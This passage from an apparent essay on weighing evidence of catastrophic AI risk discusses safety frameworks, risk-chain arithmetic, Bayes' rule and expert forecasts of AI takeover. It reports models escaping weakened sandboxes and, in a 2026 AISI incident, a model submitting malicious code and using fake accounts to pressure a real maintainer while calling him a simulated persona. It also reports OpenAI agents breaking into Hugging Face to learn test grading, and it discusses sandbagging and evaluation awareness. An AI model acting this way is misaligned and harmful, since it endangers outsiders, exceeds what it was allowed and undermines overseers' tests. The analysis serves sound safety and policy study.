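The three studies give sample sizes or run counts, from which readers can calculate confidence intervals. None of them estimates the probability that somebody will use a model to hurt people. Developers' safety frameworks, which are supposed to connect test results to decisions, rarely give that probability either.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

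The scores were especially low for risk tolerance, the largest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. All 12 companies scored below 25%. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable definition. Most companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risks can be challenging.

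These scores have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may be better or worse than companies' actual practices, and some of the scoring was subjective. AI developers are assessing abilities that didn't exist a year ago, whereas nuclear engineers have had decades to estimate how often a pump fails. The study covers policies rather than test reports, so it can't show how often system cards give sample sizes or uncertainty intervals. Companies have also revised their frameworks since 2025.

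Vague thresholds affect what an employee can report. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to delay any model that more than doubled novices' success in a laboratory trial, an employee could compare the trial's result with that promise. But an employee will have trouble showing that a company broke a promise to prevent "unacceptable" risk, and may have to rely instead on the law's protection for reports of danger.

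Outside evaluators also tend to state their final conclusions in words rather than probabilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research, using access to the model and some information from the company. METR wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate that work. Readers will interpret "unlikely" differently. American intelligence agencies use it for a probability between 20% and 45%, whereas the UN's climate panel uses it for anything up to 33%. METR's "unlikely" could therefore mean 30% under either definition, but 2% only under the climate panel's.

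## How far does an evaluation result support a claim about catastrophe?

Even if evaluators replaced every "unlikely" with a number, most of their numbers would describe what a model does in a test. Several other things have to go wrong before a dangerous ability kills anyone. In the researcher's case, the model must be able to help novices as much as the test suggests. Somebody who wants to cause an epidemic must get access to the model and try to use it. The model's safeguards must fail, and so must outside defences, such as suppliers' checks on orders and police work. Finally, the attack must hurt more than 50 people.

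The steps are much the same when the danger is a model acting by itself. The harmful inclination is then the model's, and the access is to computers, money or equipment it could misuse.

### From a test score to mass harm

Some invented estimates for the researcher's model show how quickly uncertainty grows along this chain:

| Step (hypothetical numbers) | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
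| The model really gives novices this ability | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Someone who wants to cause mass harm tries within a year | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| That person gets access to the model | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| The model's safeguards fail | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Outside defences fail | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **0.012%** | **1.2%** | **18%** |

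The best guesses multiply to 1.2%, which matches the researcher's original estimate. The last five steps multiply to that estimate's 2% chance of an attack. No step has a range wider than a factor of 10, but the range for the whole chain spans a factor of about 1,500. The ends of that range are extreme cases, since all six guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out and the range shrinks to roughly 0.15% to 4%.

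A capability evaluation provides evidence about only the first step. If a perfect test confirmed the ability, the best guess would rise to 2%, but the range would still be about 0.3% to 7%, because most of the uncertainty is about safeguards, defences and the size of the attack.

Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. People often estimate each step for an average attacker instead, which can be badly misleading. Suppose one would-be attacker in five is skilled:

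| Attackers (hypothetical numbers) | Safeguards fail | Defences fail | More than 50 hurt | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (20%) | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Unskilled (80%) | 40% | 5% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 50% | 13.6% |

The average for each step matches the best guess above, and multiplying the averages gives 5%. The real figure is 13.6%, because nine out of ten people who get past both the safeguards and the defences are skilled, and skilled attackers also tend to do more damage. This raises the estimate for the whole chain from 1.2% to 3.3%.

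Dependence can also make the true figure lower. A company that thinks its model may be dangerous will often add safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, so the safeguards may be least likely to fail when the ability is real.

Dividing a disaster into enough steps can also make its probability look negligible. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to less than 3%. A chain of steps describes only one route to disaster, so the total risk is higher if there are others.

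An employee doesn't need to fill in a table like this, and nobody could do so reliably. But a report is harder to dismiss as speculation if it gives some reason to believe each step between the test score and an epidemic.

### Why a test can be wrong in either direction

Elicitation often improves after a model's release. A developer's staff may spend a few weeks on a test, whereas users have months to find better instructions and tools. An evaluation that was accurate when it was run can therefore be out of date months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

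A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The evidence that models do this on their own is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the support from two studies of sandbagging as speculative. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for a related problem, sabotage of research, and found no confirmed cases. These results are somewhat reassuring, but successful sandbagging looks the same as inability, so testers would expect to miss some of it.

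Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, matters most when testers want to know how the model will behave. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will be better than its behavior at other times.

Other features of tests exaggerate the risk. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and AISI's hardest cyber range had no human defenders. Both choices are reasonable in a test of ability, but the score then measures the first step of the chain and doesn't forecast attacks. Artificial tasks are a more awkward problem. Uuk and colleagues criticise a well-known study of self-preservation because its scenarios made harmful action the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal. A model may also treat the people in a scenario as fictional, so its conduct may be weak evidence of how it would treat real people.

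### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an estimate. Suppose that before the test, a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose also that the test flags 80% of models that have the capability and 20% of models that don't.

Imagine 1,000 such models. About 100 are capable, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 incapable models. The probability that a flagged model is capable is therefore

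80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

The test passes 20 capable models and 720 incapable ones, so a model that passes has about a 3% chance (20 ÷ 740) of being capable.

A positive result from a fairly good test thus triples the probability of the capability but still leaves it below 50%. If the later steps have a combined chance of 2%, as before, the risk of catastrophe rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. A second positive result from a different test of the same quality would raise the probability of the capability to 64%, slightly more than the researcher's 60% confidence, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests use the same badly designed questions, the second result adds little evidence.

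Now suppose that capable models pass 60% of the time, because of weak elicitation, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Then 60 of the 100 capable models pass, along with the same 720 incapable ones. The probability that a passing model is capable is now 60 ÷ 780, or about 8%, only slightly below the researcher's initial 10%, so a company that cites a pass has shown very little. A positive result is also weaker evidence for someone warning of danger, since it now raises the probability only to 18%.

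Nobody knows the error rates of dangerous-capability evaluations, because evaluators rarely find out for certain that a model they cleared had the dangerous capability. The starting estimate is also a matter of judgment, and someone who started at 50% would end at 80% after the same positive result.

### Tests of how a model behaves

Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tests whether its models stay inside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

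The drop from 39% to about 3% is large, but the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is negligible. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Suppose a model recognised the test in 80% of scenarios and always behaved well in those. A 3.1% overall rate would then mean a 15.5% rate in the 20% of scenarios it took to be real.

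The rates also don't apply to ordinary use. They come from situations that Anthropic set up with a weak sandbox, and most work people give the model doesn't involve escaping one.

AISI unintentionally collected evidence from outside the laboratory. According to its *Incident Report*, it was running cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters off when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, 2026. The technical report, quoted on software developer Willison's weblog, states that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these, from 43 runs, to Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to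 accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

AISI's own mistakes contributed to the models' behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI also said it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions against manipulating people. Still, people give AI agents badly specified work every day, so unsolvable tasks are not unusual.

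### Replaying the July incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would be weaker evidence about how it treats real people. AISI investigated this in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

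During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, removed the misleading language and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk this time.

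With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The investigators counted preparing for an attack as well as attempting one. Adding a section that explicitly forbade attacks stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A safety test that only asked the model questions would have missed the problem.

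Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found supported a conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

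AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
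| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zero rates are not equally reliable. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so a more capable model with the same inclination might have attacked. Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low because the model ran out of room for its working text in 153 of its 200 runs.

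GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model might behave differently on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

The newer Claude models' low rates may result from better training or from the models recognising the test. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs, while later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

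Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. That seems right, because in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, although that traffic was real work.

A low overall count of incidents is less reassuring if the model rarely had both the means and a motive to misbehave. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a batch of records containing a fourth case. A wider scan of some 481 million records found no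 others as serious. However, that scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million records for closer review, and in most of those the model may have had no reason to attack anyone. The overall rate therefore matters less than how often a model misbehaves when it has both the means and a motive, and AISI's 43 runs are more informative about that.

In the chain from capability to harm, the July incident is good evidence of the model's inclination, at least during difficult cyber tasks with safeguards off, but poor evidence of scale. The target was the maintainer of a small project, and nothing published suggests that a successful attack would have come close to killing 50 people or costing $1 billion.

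### Grading the evidence separately from the likelihood

The researcher may have a controlled trial for the first step of the chain and only a hunch about outside defences. Once the probabilities are multiplied together, a reader can't tell which estimate came from the trial and which from the hunch. In their October 2026 review of loss of control, Uuk and colleagues avoid this by grading the quality of evidence without estimating a probability. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system.

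They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a model's ability to copy itself. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They scored each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each question, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

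A study with any insufficient score is rated "speculative". One with mostly cautionary scores makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found, and one with mostly reasonable scores makes it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". After combining the studies of each property, the reviewers rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including strategic deception. They rated self-copying speculative because two studies of similar quality disagreed. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible.

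"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the property but that the evidence has serious limitations. It does not mean the property is unlikely, so a company would be misusing the phrase if it quoted it to show that a risk is small, as would an employee who quoted it as proof of danger. In the letter to the Attorney General, the researcher could also separate likelihood from strength of evidence by giving a rough probability and then saying which steps have been tested and which are guesses.

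The grades are fairly fragile. Uuk and colleagues worked out what stricter and more lenient raters might have concluded. Strict raters would have called six properties speculative, while lenient ones would have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible. The grade for situational awareness moved from highly implausible to weakly plausible. The three raters also had access to some of the same AI-generated critiques of the studies, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three people working independently.

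A more basic problem is that under these rules, several weak studies never count for more than one. Strategic deception, with seven assessments, gets the same grade as goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training), which has one. Judge Wright let EPA combine inconclusive studies of lead, and Bayes' rule supports doing so. If four independent studies are each twice as likely to give a positive result when a property exists as when it doesn't, four positive results raise a 10% estimate to 64%. But many studies of deception steer the model strongly towards deceiving someone. Because they share this weakness, another such study would add much less than the formula suggests.

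The grades also go out of date. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues say their assessment lags behind current systems. AISI has since found that several newer models often suspect the purpose of a test, so an employee who relied on the "weakly implausible" grade for situational awareness in December 2026 would be describing old models.

No study in the review got a reasonable score for whether its findings would hold in the real world. That may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because responsible researchers can't test a model by letting it try to spread across the real internet. AISI got its most realistic evidence only because its controls failed. Requiring high-quality evidence for reasonable belief would therefore exclude the worst dangers for reasons unrelated to how likely they are.

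## Does expert disagreement make a belief unreasonable?

Much of the evidence about the worst dangers is expert judgment, and experts on AI disagree enormously. A developer's lawyer could argue that nobody can have reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophe that many well-informed people consider very unlikely. The researcher could answer by listing equally eminent people who fear such a catastrophe. Neither argument is strong under the disinterested-observer test. Experts who seem to contradict each other have also often answered different questions.

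### What the forecasts are about

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In its May and June 2026 survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

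Fifty deaths is almost exactly SB 53's threshold, but the question is broader than the Act. It covers accidents such as an AI error in a power grid, which the Act's list of incidents would mostly exclude. It also covers a long period. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by then.

The same experts considered a far larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, much less likely. Their median estimate was a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly.

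Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got much higher numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds in which the experts read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 21.5%. But "catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million deaths is far fewer than 10% of humanity, which is about 800 million people.

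Different definitions don't fully explain the gap, since 21.5% is also higher than the other panel's implied 15% for a much smaller event over about the same period. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the institute's question left out intangible harm. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

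An older survey, from 2023, is still the largest. In it, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The survey used four wordings, three of which produced a median of 5% and one 10% (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). However, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. In another survey, extinction was the biggest worry for only 3% of researchers (RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). That is compatible with a 5% median, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry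 more about something more likely.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10% of humanity killed | 2030 | 0.08% to 1% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | 2% to 10% (medians) |
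| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |

Forecasts of AI capabilities are a separate matter. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A company could not fairly cite those dates to show that experts think the danger is distant, because a model could help someone grow a virus before it outperforms professionals in all those occupations.

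Capability forecasts can also be checked sooner, and the panel's forecasts have looked too low. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. By November, public models had a 27-hour horizon at 50% success. The simple curve from earlier converts that to almost 7 hours at 80%, although METR used newer tasks. Experts who underestimate capability may still be right about risk, but their record is a reason not to treat their median as an upper limit.

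### Christiano and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and no person could stop them.

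A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He thinks AI could soon improve so quickly that people lose control of it partway through. He thinks slowing down at that point would be hard, because the companies' security is too weak to stop someone from stealing their work and racing ahead. He also doubts that their risk assessments are good enough to reveal the problem in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI had influenced him, and that he was speaking as a private citizen.

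Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover. A critic can therefore dispute the speed of progress, the chance of losing control, or both.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for comparing AI to earlier technologies such as electricity, mainly dispute the second. They published their latest views in September, after a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how a test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known security methods would have prevented the break-in. The public also learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were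 still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangers to keep appearing gradually, which would give people time to respond, and are cautiously optimistic that better controls can keep pace if companies invest in them.

They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. These concessions make Christiano's concern about companies' competence more plausible, but they don't show that a takeover is near. The two sides mostly accept the same facts about 2026 but disagree about whether the next failures will also be small enough to learn from.

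Yann LeCun, another well-known AI scientist, is far more optimistic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) associates him with a scenario in which people won't build unfriendly AI and the chance of an existential catastrophe is below 0.01%. Christiano's figure for a single year is about a thousand times higher.

### Are these probabilities worth anything?

Perhaps nobody should use estimates that differ this much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. They argue that extinction by AI has no useful reference class, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide almost no evidence about whether people can control superintelligence. Scientists can estimate the risk from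 a giant asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but they have no agreed model of how AI progress could lead to disaster.

That leaves forecasters with personal judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The organisers then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that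 go beyond AI.

A good track record wouldn't identify the right forecaster either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it might take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart by the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. This somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because roughly 100,000 would be enough if they answered the same questions, or roughly 1,000 if every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. But someone who predicts rare floods and epidemics well might still predict AI badly.

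Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. Such self-selection can have a large effect. Before the public event mentioned above began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

This is a strong objection to a policy that makes sense at a 3% risk of extinction but not at 0.3%. It is a much weaker objection to an employee's report, for three reasons. First, disasters as large as those SB 53 covers have happened before. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, for example, did about $10 billion in damage. Second, some of the steps between a test score and an attack can be measured, such as how often suppliers miss a suspicious order. Third, Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, because a government that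 restricts people owes them a justification they can accept. A researcher who writes to the Attorney General doesn't restrict anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers.

Courts and agencies have also relied on expert judgment when they had no data on how often a harm had occurred. Judge Bright had no count of people who had died from asbestos in drinking water, and the EPA could not say how many children leaded petrol had harmed. In both cases, though, doctors already knew that the substance was dangerous at some dose. These cases therefore support the fear that an AI model will assist with a known kind of weapon more than the fear of an AI takeover, which has never happened in any form.

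Another reply is that a manager who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose releasing a model would earn $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. On those figures alone, release makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A manager who releases the model without estimating the risk has acted as if the chance were below 1%. This argument doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. Sometimes no estimate is needed, because a precaution such as better computer security is worth taking at almost any plausible level of risk.

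### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had opposed the bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both statements and argue that such a high standard can keep a risk from ever being studied. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot produced threats against some users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a technology can look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions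 before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation used earlier for failed attempts.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The history is accurate, but they chose cases in which the warnings were right. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, but researchers later found that the mechanism behind the tumours doesn't apply to people.

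Their opponents' best argument is that a low standard of evidence would make almost any fear count as reasonable, since people can imagine a disaster for every technology. The harm a precaution does is often certain and immediate. If a state restricts the release of open models to prevent an attack that may never come, small companies that rely on those models lose them now. Martin Casado, an investor, therefore wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers made the narrower demand that the risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" when a policy is "highly committal".

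That condition brings the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues mostly want governments to make companies investigate and disclose risks, which is a much smaller commitment for a state than a ban. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

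After his veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice, and Bommasani became one of the two lead writers of their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report counts predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm, because the science of AI evaluation is too immature for policymakers to insist on something like a drug trial. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers to get information that companies don't publish. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report came out. The report doesn't endorse any particular bill or determine how a court would interpret the statute, but a developer would have trouble arguing that California's policymakers counted only past injuries as evidence.

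In the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm. An employee's disclosure eases this dilemma because it can give a government evidence without committing it to any measure. How much evidence more burdensome responses need, and who should have to supply it, are separate questions.

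### Informed minorities and bare opinions

Two reasonable people can look at the same evidence and hold opposite beliefs. After a positive result on the test in the earlier Bayes' rule example, someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, but someone who started at 1% should move only to about 4%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the test can't show whose starting estimate was right. A court doesn't have to decide that, because it asks only what a disinterested observer *could* conclude. Federal judges have also held that an employee may report a danger even if reasonable people support the policy behind it.

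A survey median is much weaker evidence against the researcher's belief than disagreement from colleagues who have examined the data, because the forecasters surveyed have never seen the company's unpublished test. The median shows roughly what an informed person might have believed before seeing the test results.

Expertise also has to be relevant to the question. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The most worried, however, knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and people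 may read about safety because they are already worried. Still, the results are a reason to ask what an expert knows about the particular danger before giving weight to their opinion.

Suppose the Attorney General receives two letters about the virology model. In one, an employee writes that leading scientists fear an AI takeover, so the release must be dangerous. In the other, the researcher writes that untrained volunteers got most of the way through growing a virus, and explains how staff scored the test. The researcher also includes the manager's objection that the volunteers had more help than a real attacker would, explains why they disagree, and says that a controlled trial without that help would settle the matter.

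The first employee may have more famous people on their side, but hasn't explained why their fears apply to this model. The researcher may be wrong, and may be the only person in the company who holds this view, but an observer can check each part of the reasoning and see what would disprove it.

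## How much evidence should each kind of decision require?

The researcher's letter gives the Attorney General enough to start asking questions, but probably not enough to justify keeping the model off the market. Environmental and drug law also require less evidence for a warning than for a ban. Securities law mostly deals with warnings, and evaluation reports mostly lead to decisions by the developer.

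| | What triggers a duty | Who must show what | How probability and severity combine | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental law | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | The company reports what it knows; an agency that wants a limit must justify it | A small chance of grave harm can count as much as a larger chance of lesser harm | EPA may order tests or restrict the product |
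| Drug law | Some evidence that the drug caused a serious, unexpected event | The company must show before sale that the drug is safe and works | FDA weighs harm against benefit; the gravest reactions have shorter deadlines | FDA may require a warning, halt a trial or refuse approval |
| Securities law | A statement that would mislead investors without a further material fact | Investors who sue must prove that the fact was material | Judges balance the probability of an event against its effect on the company | The company corrects the statement or risks a lawsuit |
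| Capability evaluations | A result at a threshold, or one too close to rule the capability out | The developer tests its own model and judges the result | Thresholds describe severity; few reports estimate the probability of harm | The developer adds safeguards under its own policy |

Legislators and judges worked out the legal standards one dispute at a time, but a short calculation explains much of the pattern.

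### The cost of being wrong

Anyone who has to respond to an uncertain warning can make two mistakes. They can act on a false alarm, which costs C, or ignore a real danger, which costs L. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and suppose for now that acting prevents the whole loss. The expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p)C if they act, and the expected loss is pL if they don't. Acting is the better choice when

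pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 99, it makes sense to act when the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. A 2% chance is therefore enough to act on, even though 49 out of 50 such alarms will be false.

The line depends only on the ratio of C to L. If a civil court considers a wrong verdict equally bad for either side, C equals L and the line is 50%, the ordinary preponderance standard. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the line for convicting is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, an employee should need a 50% chance of an epidemic before writing a letter only if a needless letter does as much harm as an epidemic.

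Nobody knows L for the researcher's model, but the formula can show how large L must be to justify a precaution. At the researcher's estimate of 1.2%, L must be more than about 82 times C. So a fully effective precaution that wastes $10 million when the alarm is false is worth taking against any loss above $823 million. SB 53's threshold for property damage is higher than that.

### When the possible loss is vast

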